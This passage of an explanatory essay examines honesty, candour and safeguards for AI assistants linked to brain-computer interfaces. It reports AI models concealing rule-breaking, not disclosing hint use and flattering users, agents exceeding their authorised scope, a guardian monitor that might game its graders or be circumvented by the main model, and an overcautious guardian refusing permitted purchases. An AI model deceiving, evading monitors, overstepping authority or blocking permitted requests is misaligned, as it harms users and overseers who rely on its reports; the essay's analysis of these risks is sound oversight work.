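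Giving the thirsty woman a chosen belief, such as "my carer can't be trusted", would require knowing what pattern of activity that belief would have in her brain. Nobody knows this for any belief of that kind, and the pattern probably differs from person to person. Even the best implants still decode most free thoughts as gibberish. Without a way to read the belief, an AI would have no target pattern and no way to measure whether it had succeeded.

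It would then need to activate the right neurons without activating their neighbours. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, but today's implants have at most a few thousand electrodes, each of which stimulates many neurons at once. The change would also have to last after the current stopped, which means altering connections between neurons. Finally, the belief would have to fit with everything else she knows. If she remembers years of kindness from her carer, a sudden, unexplained suspicion might seem to her like a symptom.

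A device could send her a sentence in code, for instance as strokes on a fingertip that stand for letters. If she can tell which of four directions a stroke takes with 76% accuracy, each stroke conveys about 0.82 bits by Wolpaw's formula. At a second and a half per stroke, she would receive about 0.55 bits a second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that ordinary speech conveys about 39 bits a second, roughly 70 times as much. She would also have to learn the code, and once she had, she could doubt the message as she would any other.

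For now, an assistant's words therefore reach BCI users through their eyes and ears. Bradford Smith reads Grok's drafts on his laptop. Language is far better than any electrode at changing beliefs, because the listener's own brain turns the words into thoughts. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, people often didn't notice the influence. A stimulator could still affect how a person receives those words. If one company's software both adjusted a patient's mood and wrote the messages on her screen, it could learn to present a suggestion when she felt most trusting, without having to solve any of the problems of writing a belief into her brain.

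## Why should an AI system connected to a mind be held to honesty, and what would that demand?

A company whose software adjusts a patient's mood and also writes the messages on her screen could mislead her without a single false sentence. A rule against lying would therefore not be enough to protect her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want such systems to owe their users what a doctor or lawyer owes. Their case rests mostly on what users cannot check or notice. With one more premise, about how people recognise their own thoughts, it runs as follows:

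1. The user cannot check how the system interprets her brain signals.
2. The system may act before she has time to reflect.
3. It may use signals she does not know she is producing.
4. What it delivers may lack the marks by which people tell an outside source from their own thought.
5. Long use may change her brain.
6. Anyone with this much power over a person who cannot monitor it owes her more than an ordinary seller does.

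The system and the company behind it must therefore be honest with the user and tell her what she needs to know to judge the system. The last premise is moral, and the law already applies it to doctors, lawyers and trustees, so few people would reject it outright. The dispute is about whether BCI users are in the same position as patients or clients, which varies a good deal between devices.

### How much of the argument holds today

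Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry most about verification asymmetry, in which the system interprets the user's brain signals but the user cannot check the interpretation. They contrast this with typing, where a person sees at once whether the right letter has appeared. They overstate the contrast, because people who use an implant to write or move a cursor can check the result, though they can't tell how much of it came from the AI.

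The asymmetry is much stronger when there is no message for people to compare with what they intended. A man with an adaptive stimulator can't feel whether his beta rhythm is at 18 or 28, and someone wearing a headband can't tell whether a stress score of seven should have been four. People may also be too ready to believe such readings. In 2014, Sabrina Ali, Michael Lifshitz and Amir Raz built a fake brain scanner, partly from an old hair dryer. They used a conjuring trick to make it appear to read students' minds, and most of the students believed it did.

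Devices that produce movement or deliver stimulation already routinely act before the user can reflect. An adaptive stimulator changes its current without the user's approval, and T15's voice decoder plays each sound almost immediately. His text decoder is slower, so he has time to object. Speed is not harmful in itself. Anti-lock brakes work faster than any driver could, and drivers are glad to have them. It matters more whether the user can undo what the system did, because she can move a cursor back but can't take back a word her carer has already heard.

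In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski fears that soldiers with closed-loop devices could undergo "cognitive autocorrect". Just as autocorrect sometimes changes a writer's meaning before the writer notices, the software could adjust soldiers' states without them knowing how it had done so or what it had inferred about them. His article is an opinion piece about future equipment, and he accepts that such devices cannot implant motives or goals. But his point about consent applies to patients now, since someone can agree to a stimulator in general and still have no idea what it is doing at a given moment.

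Devices already make small-scale use of signals that people don't know they are producing, such as the error responses that help some spellers catch mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues imagine a more advanced system for a person paralysed in all four limbs. It would detect the brain preparing a movement before the person was aware of intending it. They would let the system use this early activity to become more responsive, but not to start the movement until the person consciously intended it. This rule is sensible but hard to apply in practice. The piano that Nancy Smith played through her implant apparently played notes before she was aware of intending them, yet they were the notes she wanted.

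The premise about source marks mostly concerns the future, but an experiment from 1910 makes it plausible. The psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, while looking at a screen on which she secretly projected a very faint picture of the object. They mistook the picture for their own imagination. One participant noticed that the banana was standing on end and concluded that they must have been thinking of it growing.

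Today's artificial sensations are easier to recognise. Nathan Copeland's artificial sense of touch tingled, and people with electrodes in the visual cortex see spots of light. Moods are an exception. The woman who suddenly despaired when doctors switched on the wrong electrode contact could not tell from the feeling itself where it came from. People can also forget where ordinary text came from, though more slowly. In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of people take turns naming members of a category, then asked them to recall their own answers, and they occasionally claimed somebody else's. A man who works with an AI's drafts every day could easily mistake one of its jokes or opinions for his own.

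The strongest evidence that an implant can change the brain comes from monkeys. In 2006, Andrew Jackson, Jaideep Mavoori and Eberhard Fetz fitted monkeys with a small circuit that detected spikes at one site in the motor cortex and immediately stimulated another. After a day or two, stimulating the first site produced movements more like those from the second, and the change lasted for over a week after the pairing stopped. Learning the violin also changes the brain, so showing that an implant can do so proves little by itself. The change is worrying when it serves the device's maker and the user did not choose it. Nobody has shown that an AI assistant has altered a BCI user's judgement in this way.

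The argument is therefore strongest for people who depend on an implant and have few other ways to respond, and for devices that stimulate the brain or score mental states. It is weaker for a healthy person with a sleep headband, who can stop wearing it.

### Four standards and a pharmacy

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish two rules that people often run together. For every statement S that a system makes:

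truthful: states(S) ⇒ S is true

honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

"Truthful AI" favours truthfulness over honesty as a public standard, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something. No system can always be right, so the paper proposes penalising only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that an AI system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

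Their definition of honesty is narrower than the one used so far, because it doesn't rule out trying to create false beliefs. It leaves a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and stating a particular falsehood, a system can do both by coming to believe it.

A speech decoder could do this without any bad intent. In the earlier example, the man wanted his walker, but his decoder gave "water" a probability of 0.87. Suppose customers prefer decoders that report high confidence, so the developer raises λ, the weight of the language model, from 1 to 2. The odds for "water" rise from about 7 to 1 to about 133 to 1, and the decoder now reports 99% confidence. It is honest in Evans and colleagues' sense because it accurately reports its own estimate, but the man still wants his walker. To find the problem, the developer would have to compare the reported confidence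 with sentences whose meaning the man had confirmed.

Both rules allow a system to keep quiet, but candour requires it to disclose, without being asked, what the user needs to know to judge the system. Non-manipulation forbids influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, whether or not the system says anything false.

Suppose the woman with the EEG speller is running out of blood-pressure tablets and asks her assistant where to get more. It replies, "Hill Street Pharmacy has them for $12 and can deliver today." This is true, but Hill Street pays the assistant's maker for each order, and another pharmacy nearby sells the same tablets for $7. The reply is also honest, as long as nobody designed it to make her think Hill Street was her only option. It still fails the duty of candour, because she can't judge the recommendation without knowing about the payment.

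Other versions of the reply fail in other ways.

| What the assistant does | Truthful? | Honest? | Candid? | Free of manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Hill Street's correct price and nothing else | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discloses the payment, but calls Hill Street the cheapest because its price list is out of date | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calls Hill Street the cheapest although its list shows a cheaper shop, which has in fact closed | Yes | No | No | No |
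| Discloses the payment, the cheaper shop and its use of EEG, then repeats the offer whenever she seems anxious | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems not to mislead people with true statements, but they consider that standard too vague to enforce in general. They hope users can partly make up for this by asking follow-up questions, such as asking a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. This is a good idea for someone with a keyboard, but at eight correct characters a minute, the woman would need more than eight minutes to spell the question. Candour therefore matters most for users with the slowest interfaces, because they depend most on what the assistant volunteers.

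Testing only the language model can also miss ways the product misleads its user. Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats a claim that other staff know to be false. Similarly, one program could remove Hill Street's competitors from a list before a language model reads it. The model would then call Hill Street the cheapest, without any component having stated something it disbelieved.

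In the fiduciary proposal, the duty of loyalty requires the system to be candid and to avoid conflicts of interest, which means not putting profit or a third party's interests above the user's welfare. The duty of care covers competent design, testing and monitoring, and requires the system to support the user's ability to make informed decisions. The duty of confidentiality requires it to expose as little revealing brain data as possible and to share that data only on terms the user has agreed to. If the assistant told Hill Street that the user seemed anxious about running out, it would breach confidentiality even if she paid no more as a result.

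Loyalty has to include avoiding conflicts of interest, because disclosing them can make things worse. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Hill Street's payment might influence the woman's choice even after the assistant mentioned it, so the maker would do better to refuse it.

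### What AI can do with text alone

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from people without implants. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, volunteers rated a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

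The AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and volunteers whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect it. If people who can type at full speed can't filter out falsehoods, a BCI user who can barely interrupt is even less likely to. This is a strong reason to make developers, rather than users, responsible for accuracy.

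The AI was also better at persuading people to donate. In a separate experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised an average of 6.6 pence more, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the opinion volunteers again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. The volunteers had talked to strangers in a paid study, in conversations that mostly lasted less than 15 minutes. Someone who speaks through an assistant may use it all day for years, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or lead people to discount what the assistant says.

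Flattery may be harder to resist than argument because people like it. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Volunteers who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

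Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An assistant trained on EEG signs of pleasure or engagement would have a similar problem, but the feedback would arrive every second, without the user choosing to give it.

Developers also have evidence that models sometimes conceal things. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models tasks in which they could secretly break a rule or withhold relevant information. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of tests, and in 0.4% after training meant to prevent it. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

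In another 2025 study, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models disclosed using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about a quarter of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer. Newer models have replaced both of these, so the rates are out of date. But if the woman asks an assistant why it chose Hill Street, it still may not give her the real reason.

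### Teams with a misleading AI

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested whether brain signals could protect people from an AI that misled them. Seventeen volunteers in virtual reality looked out from a drone flying over countryside. As each object came into view, a marker appeared on it, red if the AI had classified it as a target and blue if not. The volunteers knew that the AI made mistakes. They had two and a half seconds to decide for themselves whether the object was a target, and then rated their confidence. In half the sessions, the scene was dark, which made the task harder.

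The "deception" was a marker of the wrong colour. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement chosen strategically to benefit the speaker, so by their definition this AI wasn't lying.

Baker's team trained a classifier for each volunteer to predict, from the EEG around the time the marker appeared, whether that person's decision would be correct. The volunteers worked alone, and the researchers later combined their results into every possible team of two, four, six or eight people and compared ways of reaching a joint decision. The table gives the accuracy of eight-person teams in the dark.

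| How the team decided | When the AI was wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| EEG classifiers only | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| EEG and stated confidence | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best member alone | 82.6% | 91.0% |

When the AI was right, majority votes were correct 99% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than a coin toss. The same marker had misled most of the team, so adding members no longer cancelled out mistakes. The researchers think the EEG helped because the volunteers' visual areas distinguished targets from other objects within about 0.3 seconds, even when the volunteers then followed the AI. They had also predicted that the EEG-only teams would beat the best member, which did not happen.

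The benefit is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because a team doesn't know when the AI is wrong. Over all trials, using EEG alone instead of a majority vote gained two percentage points. The averages imply that the AI was wrong in about 17% of the dark trials, or roughly 25 per volunteer. The paper's 11.7 million simulated decisions therefore draw on only a few hundred real ones from the condition that matters most. Each classifier also seems to have scored some of the trials used to train it, which would inflate its accuracy. The idea still needs to be tested on real teams working live.

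The evidence that the wrong markers caused harm is much clearer than the evidence that the EEG could repair it. A general warning that the AI could be wrong did not protect the volunteers. Kamienski cites a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people followed wrong AI advice nearly 80% of the time. Every marker in Baker's experiment looked equally certain, so we can't tell from it whether flagging the doubtful ones would have helped, but that is an obvious next test.

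A dishonest system could use the same kind of signal to deceive people. If EEG can reveal, before a person answers, that she has recognized a cue as misleading, the system could learn which cues she doubts and replace them with more convincing ones.

### What the system would have to do

First, the system should mark what comes from it. On a screen, it could show drafted words in a different colour. In conversation, the listener may also need to know, as with Neuralink's optional greeting for phone calls. If a future device delivers messages by stimulation, its designers could reserve one sensation to announce them. Even a slight signal can help, since a click from the projector in Perky's experiment would have told participants that the images they saw were not imagined. Long-term users might find constant marks tiresome, so they should be able to hide them and bring them back later.

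The system should also report its uncertainty in a form that someone can test. About 80% of the words a decoder displays with 80% confidence should be right. Scores for mental states need particular care because a wrong score can affect the person. In a 2014 study, Christina Draganich and Kristi Erdal told volunteers that equipment had measured how well they slept the previous night, then gave them made-up results. Those told they had slept well did better on a test of attention and mental arithmetic, regardless of how well they thought they had slept. The study was small, but it suggests that a headband should not display a rough guess about stress as if it were a precise measurement.

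An AI system must disclose its interests briefly, when the user is making the choice. "Hill Street pays us for orders. Another pharmacy nearby charges $7" takes a few seconds to read. A paragraph in the terms of service would not be enough, since the woman can't be expected to remember it when she runs out of tablets. A Neuralink user offered Grok should likewise be told that Musk has a financial interest in both, and whether she can choose another assistant.

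The system should not use involuntary reactions to persuade, though it can respond to them in other ways. If the woman's brain shows an error response when the wrong letter appears, the speller may delete the letter, because she has asked for help with spelling. A tutor may give her an easier exercise when her attention drops. But neither should use the same recordings to find the sales pitch she is least able to resist. It is harder to decide what to allow when she has asked to be persuaded, for instance by a coach meant to get her to do her physiotherapy. She could reasonably let it use her reactions for that one goal, provided she can withdraw permission and see what it has been doing.

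Lastly, the system should not present a guess as the user's intention. If it guesses that she wants water, it should ask "Did you mean water?", which leaves her free to say no, rather than tell her "You want water." Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people often accept and even defend choices they never made, so a wrong guess stated as fact could become partly true. If a doctor asks whether she wants an operation and she accepts a drafted "yes", the notes should also say that an AI wrote the answer and that she approved it.

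Bhattacharjee and colleagues want a second AI model, the guardian model, to enforce rules of this kind, but most of these rules would be worth having even if a human auditor checked compliance only once a month.

### Objections

A BCI user's position differs from that of someone with a phone. She may be unable to reply quickly, her device may record reactions she would have kept to herself, and she can't walk away from an assistant she also relies on to speak. The law holds doctors to a higher standard than car dealers for similar reasons, even though both use the same words. Singling out brains may still seem arbitrary, since companies already manipulate people through ordinary screens. This objection has merit, because Hackenburg's AI needed only text, and on today's evidence words are a bigger danger than electrodes. But it supports stricter rules for screens as much as looser ones for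 BCIs.

An artificial sensation can be honest without feeling like natural touch, as long as it varies reliably with the thing it stands for, so that a stronger pulse means a firmer grip. This answers another objection, that literal truth makes no sense for artificial senses. No fingertip touched Copeland's cup, and the tingle he felt was not what a grip feels like, so by a literal standard every prosthetic sensation is false. Software may sharpen edges or exaggerate contrast if the user knows that it does, but it misleads her when it produces the feeling of a grip with no glass there. If a force sensor fails and the software estimates the grip from a camera, it could add a distinctive buzz so that she knows to look.

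Some patients may prefer comforting falsehoods, a problem that carers of people with dementia often face. When Ian James and colleagues surveyed care staff in 2006, nearly all said they had lied to residents, typically to spare them distress. A woman who keeps asking for her dead husband may suffer fresh grief each time she hears the truth. For many users, it would be enough for the assistant to avoid painful subjects. A man with ALS can tell his assistant not to raise his prognosis, and it can comply without stating anything false. He might also choose, while still competent, to hear comforting falsehoods later on.

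It is harder to decide what to disclose about the device's performance. Suppose a completely locked-in man's decoder is failing and his family treasure the messages it produces. He might well prefer not to know, since he can do nothing about it. But his doctors will act on those messages, so somebody responsible for his care has to know, even if he has asked for silence.

Honest information can also overwhelm people. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out what matters, and a screen full of percentages would do the same to someone who is already tired. A system should therefore interrupt only when it is worth the user's time. Suppose the woman needs 6 seconds to confirm a message and 3 minutes to repair a wrong one. Asking her to confirm saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 6/180, or about 3%.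 The decoder that gave "water" a probability of 0.87 had a 13% chance of being wrong, so it should have asked. If she can change a wrong television channel back in 12 seconds, the system should ask only if it is more likely wrong than right. It should practically always ask about a drug dose, because a mistake could injure her.

The most serious objection is about who decides what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that politicians could capture whatever body judges AI statements and use it for censorship or propaganda, or that its rulings could entrench beliefs that later turn out to be wrong. To reduce these risks, they would limit enforcement to egregious falsehoods, let AI systems propose unconventional views, and avoid binding judges too tightly to past decisions.

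Most of the demands above avoid this problem because they concern the product itself. The developer's logs can show which words the model wrote, its contracts show who paid the developer, and tests on confirmed sentences show whether the model's confidence was justified. The user is the authority on what she meant, wherever she has a reliable way to answer. Her best interests are harder to settle, because a loyal system could easily become bossy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the system should warn her or offer a safer option instead of overruling her, and pause to explain if she seems confused or under pressure.

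That still leaves disputed questions about the world, such as whether a new ALS drug is worth its side effects. An assistant could give her the main views with the evidence for each, and let her choose which medical sources it relies on. This would take longer than giving a single answer, and she might choose badly. But if one company or ministry picked the answer for everyone who speaks through an implant, those users would have very little chance to argue with it.

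## What limits can be built into such a system, and do they hold?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to build the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality into the device itself. Their main safeguard is a second AI model, the guardian, which checks each of the main model's actions against the user's interests before it takes effect. The main model decodes the brain signals and proposes an action, such as ordering blood-pressure tablets from Hill Street Pharmacy. The guardian then approves the order, blocks it or redirects it, for instance by having the main model show a cheaper pharmacy first. The guardian also checks every transfer of brain data.

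AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, so a safeguard can't depend on the assistant behaving well. A separate guardian might still block an action after the main model has gone wrong.

### How a guardian would learn its job

Developers first have to turn the duties into rules that a program can apply. One rule Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest is "Never expose or misuse a user's brain data without their consent." They take the idea of written rules from Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic researchers published in 2022. A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a list of principles and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. This makes the model more likely to follow the principles, but it doesn't block an answer that breaks them. The guardian would add a check while the device is running.

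Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases, such as a request to share brain recordings. The guardian could also infer rules from how human professionals handle sensitive information. Testers would then try to trick it into favouring a third party, and developers would retrain it on its failures. Developers could also try to prove mathematically that the software cannot break a few simple rules, such as a ban on sending out raw recordings.

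All of this is a design. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report no trial of a guardian with BCI users.

### What a guardian would miss

A guardian would probably work best against disloyalty, because it could check records of Hill Street's payments and its competitors' prices without interpreting brain signals.

A guardian would be much less useful against misreadings. The man who wanted his walker got "Bring me my water", a harmless sentence that a guardian would have had no reason to block. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, point out that a language model in a BCI interprets signals that the decoder has already interpreted, and that nobody can be certain what the user intended without asking. A guardian that receives only the finished sentence adds a third interpretation.

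The system would do better if it could compare the score from the brain signals with the score from context, as the second model in Zhang and Liu's MEG study does. It could then detect the conflict over "walker" and ask the man which word he meant. A camera image of a full glass beside him would also help, but it would give the system more private data to protect.

Speed is another problem. T15's voice decoder works too fast for a large model to check each sound before he hears it, and a robot arm's small corrections also happen too fast to check one by one. In practice a guardian would have to check plans, such as "pour the tea", and leave individual movements to simple limits on speed and force.

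Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on ratings may learn to satisfy its graders during evaluation and behave differently afterwards. If the expert graders like careful explanations, the guardian may learn to write them whether or not its decisions are careful. If they punish missed dangers more than needless refusals, it may learn to block anything unusual. The main model could also learn to get around the guardian. Rewarding it whenever the guardian approves an action would train it to find wordings that the guardian lets through. Developers could test for this by planting undisclosed payments in cases that look like ordinary use and counting how many the guardian catches.

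The guardian also needs a definition of the user's interests. Suppose the woman who takes blood-pressure tablets asks for salty crisps and a bottle of wine. A guardian designed to protect her health might refuse, although anyone who can walk to a shop could buy them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest letting users overrule the AI. That is the right answer for the crisps, but only if overruling is quick, because she may give up if she has to spend five minutes spelling out an objection.

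A guardian with a narrower job would avoid much of this trouble. It could check for hidden payments, unauthorised data sharing and actions nobody asked for, without having to judge what is good for her. But the company that profits from the payments may also write the guardian's rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider technical safeguards insufficient on their own, partly because developers can change them under financial pressure.

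### Asking the user to confirm

A simpler safeguard is for the assistant to ask "Order the tablets?" and wait for a yes. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, allows the agent to compare options, prepare a draft and summarise the consequences, but not to act until the user explicitly authorises it. The agent fails the test if it treats a question as an instruction, acts on the wrong target or ignores a later correction. With a BCI, though, the system may decode even an explicit "yes" incorrectly.

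Suppose an assistant takes 20 actions a day and gets 95% of them right, so one a day is wrong. If the confirmation step errs 3% of the time, it lets through one wrong action about every 33 days. It also blocks 3% of the 19 right actions, or about one every two days, and the user then has to ask again.

This calculation assumes that a misread action doesn't make a misread confirmation any more likely. But the same decoder often handles both. If the user is tired or an electrode has come loose, the decoder may misread both the request and the "no". The table shows the results for 2,000 actions over 100 days if the decoder also misreads the confirmation for half of the wrong actions.

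| Arrangement | Wrong actions carried out | Right actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 100 | 0 |
| Confirmation with unrelated errors | 3 | 57 |
| Confirmation with shared errors | 50 | 10 |

Each confirmation step makes 60 errors in 2,000 decisions, so a developer could truthfully advertise either as 97% accurate. Yet the step with shared errors lets a wrong action through every two days, while the other does so every 33 days. Developers should therefore report how many wrong actions a confirmation step catches.

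The best remedy is to take the confirmation from a separate signal. The volunteers who drank with a robotic arm brace clenched their jaws to end each phase, and many paralysed people can blink or move their eyes. For a completely locked-in person, who can't make any of these movements, the system could use a different kind of brain signal, but an electrode fault might still affect both signals.

### Supervising the assistant

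Every confirmation also takes effort. Chen and colleagues, who favour giving BCI users AI agents, discuss the objection that these agents turn users into "supervisors rather than beneficiaries". Someone who wanted an easier way to order tablets has to watch constantly for plausible mistakes, which is tiring, and then correct them over a slow interface.

Chen and colleagues reply that better training and reliable context will reduce errors, that agents can state their confidence and ask when a signal is ambiguous, and that users' corrections can help the system improve. This plan is reasonable but mostly a prediction. Answering an agent's clarifying questions is also a form of supervision. Stated confidence saves effort only if it is trustworthy, and it wasn't for some of the errors in Zhang and Liu's MEG study.

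Fewer errors could even make supervision worse. According to a summary by the regulatory-software company RegDesk, FDA guidance on devices that adjust treatment automatically defines automation bias as the tendency to believe automated information without verifying it, and complacency as a loss of vigilance when people come to trust a device.

If the assistant improves until it is right 99.5% of the time, it makes one mistake every ten days, and the user answers about 200 requests for each mistake she could catch. If she gets bored and says yes to everything, one wrong action gets through every ten days, compared with one every 33 days with the less accurate assistant and careful, independent confirmation. This is another reason to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, and to let the user reverse the rest with a single command.

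### Limits on stimulation

Designers can put fixed limits in a part of a brain stimulator that the AI cannot alter, because nobody can confirm every change the device makes to its current.

Deep brain stimulation has a customary ceiling of 30 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre of electrode in each pulse, to protect brain tissue. In the earlier example, a learned policy chose 4 milliamps and left a man with slurred speech. At that current, a 60-microsecond pulse would carry 0.24 microcoulombs, or 4 microcoulombs per square centimetre over a typical contact of 0.06 square centimetres. The ceiling would permit more than seven times as much current, so it would not have prevented the slurred speech. The man also needs a personal limit, perhaps 2.5 milliamps, which his doctor would choose after observing him at different settings.

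A limit on current can't prevent stimulation in the wrong place. Stimulation through one contact caused despair in a Parkinson's patient, so the device should also restrict which contacts the AI can use. A minimum current may be necessary too, because an AI that turns the stimulation down too far could leave a patient unable to move. The AI can still choose badly within these limits, but its worst choice is one the doctor has already judged tolerable.

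### A way to stop

A mental "stop" command passes through the same decoder as the user's other commands, so it may fail when a robot arm moves the wrong way because the decoder is misreading her. She needs a control that bypasses the decoder, such as a switch beside her cheek or a button for her carer. If she is completely locked in, someone else has to hold the control, and the device should also stop by itself when the signals become unusable.

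What "stop" should do depends on the device. An arm carrying hot tea should hold still, because letting go would be worse. Switching off a stimulator can bring back severe symptoms, so it needs a fallback mode, a safer state it enters when it detects a fault. FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* lists fallback modes among the safety features in the draft of the same FDA guidance. The agency finalised the guidance in 2023 as non-binding recommendations. The draft's examples are devices that control blood pressure or the depth of anaesthesia, but a stimulator that responds to a brain rhythm seems to fit its definition. For the man with Parkinson's, a sensible fallback would be constant stimulation at a level he has already tolerated.

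A stop button also gives power to whoever holds it. A carer who can switch off a speech implant can silence the user in the middle of an argument. A better design would let the carer stop a brain-controlled arm but leave the voice under the user's control.

### A certificate that passed while the decoder failed

Engineers want to prove that a decoder is safe before anyone relies on it. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a small change in a model's input can cause only a limited change in its output. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested how useful such guarantees are for decoders of scalp EEG.

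If f is the decoder, x is a recording and δ is a disturbance no larger than ε, the certificate guarantees that

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lε

L is an upper limit on how far the output moves for each unit of change in the input. Bindra calculated it by multiplying the limits for the network's layers. This method is valid but usually gives a much larger number than the network ever reaches.

The output is a list of scores, one for each command, and the decoder picks the highest. Suppose "left" leads "right" by 2 points and Lε is 10. A disturbance that moves the scores by 3 points is within the guarantee but can make "right" win. The lead would have to exceed √2 × 10, or about 14 points, to guarantee the choice itself, because one score can fall while the other rises.

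Bindra tested a small neural network called EEGNet on recordings from nine people who were imagining four kinds of movement. Its accuracy was 59.4% on undisturbed signals, compared with 25% for guessing. Small disturbances designed to cause errors (ε = 0.25) lowered its accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, to about 34%, but the certificate still passed for all nine people. When Bindra applied the stricter test, which requires a large enough lead, no decision passed at any level of disturbance.

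Two older kinds of decoder, which had no certificates, lost 24 and 33 points under the same conditions, so the weakness is not unique to EEGNet. Ordinary faults did similar damage. EEGNet dropped 30.9 points with strong random noise and 28.7 with the most severe loss of electrode channels.

Part of the gap comes from the loose value of L, and a tighter calculation might certify some decisions. Bindra also added the disturbances after the signals had been cleaned, so a complete device might react differently. Implants might do better because their signals are clearer, but the study didn't include any. Even so, anyone buying or approving a device should ask whether a certificate covers the correctness of the decision or only the movement of the scores. They should also check the decoder's accuracy without disturbances, since one that is wrong four times in ten is unfit to steer a wheelchair.

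### Isolation and security

Isolation limits what an AI can access. A developer could run the language model in a sandbox, a restricted environment that gives it decoded words but not the raw recordings. A misbehaving assistant would then have less to leak. Isolation could also strengthen the inner-speech password if the component that detects the phrase could not send out anything else.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to extend isolation to the chips, because a processor may contain parts from several suppliers and a compromised part could copy data or alter results. But hardware doesn't always keep programs apart as intended. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) caution in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that software repairs for such failures are often incomplete, and recommend several layers of defence.

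Removing names from brain data gives limited protection. In another of Bindra's tests, a network learned to recognise emotions from EEG. A second program then used the network's internal summary of the signals to identify which of 15 people they came from, and was right 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. Removing the most revealing parts of the summary lowered this accuracy by about 18 percentage points and hardly affected emotion recognition. The results come from only three training runs, but they are evidence against a rule that lets "anonymised" brain data circulate freely.

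Outsiders could also steal or change a BCI's recordings, make its decoder produce the wrong words or movements, or alter a stimulator's settings. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, note that pacemakers and insulin pumps carry some of the same risks, but they consider unwanted movement and false speech specific to BCIs. A patient may need surgery if somebody disables an implant.

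Cooley's *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026), a law firm article, describes industry leaders as building in security from the start, but Bagley and colleagues find that security research lags well behind what the devices can do. A 2020 survey that Schroder and colleagues cite found no encryption in any of seven earlier devices and designs, including Neuralink's, though some of the devices have probably changed since then. Encryption uses power, which is scarce in an implant that must not heat the brain, but the survey team showed that a new chip design could encrypt data within that power limit.

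Schroder and colleagues recommend encrypting data that leaves the brain, checking that nobody has altered a software update, and restoring the previous version if an update fails. They also want separate logins for viewing data and changing settings, and a way for patients to turn off the wireless connection. Some of these measures need adapting for people with paralysis. If a patient can't enter a login herself, her carer may have to do it and will then control her settings. Schroder and colleagues would also give patients the right to block a login, but this protects her only if she can use it without the carer's help.

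They also suggest that a device should stop making decisions when it detects manipulated input and let the patient decide what to do next. This could work for a robot arm. But a patient with Parkinson's can't adjust their own stimulation current every few minutes, and someone with a speech implant might have to answer through the same compromised input. A tested fallback mode and a separate stop control would serve them better.

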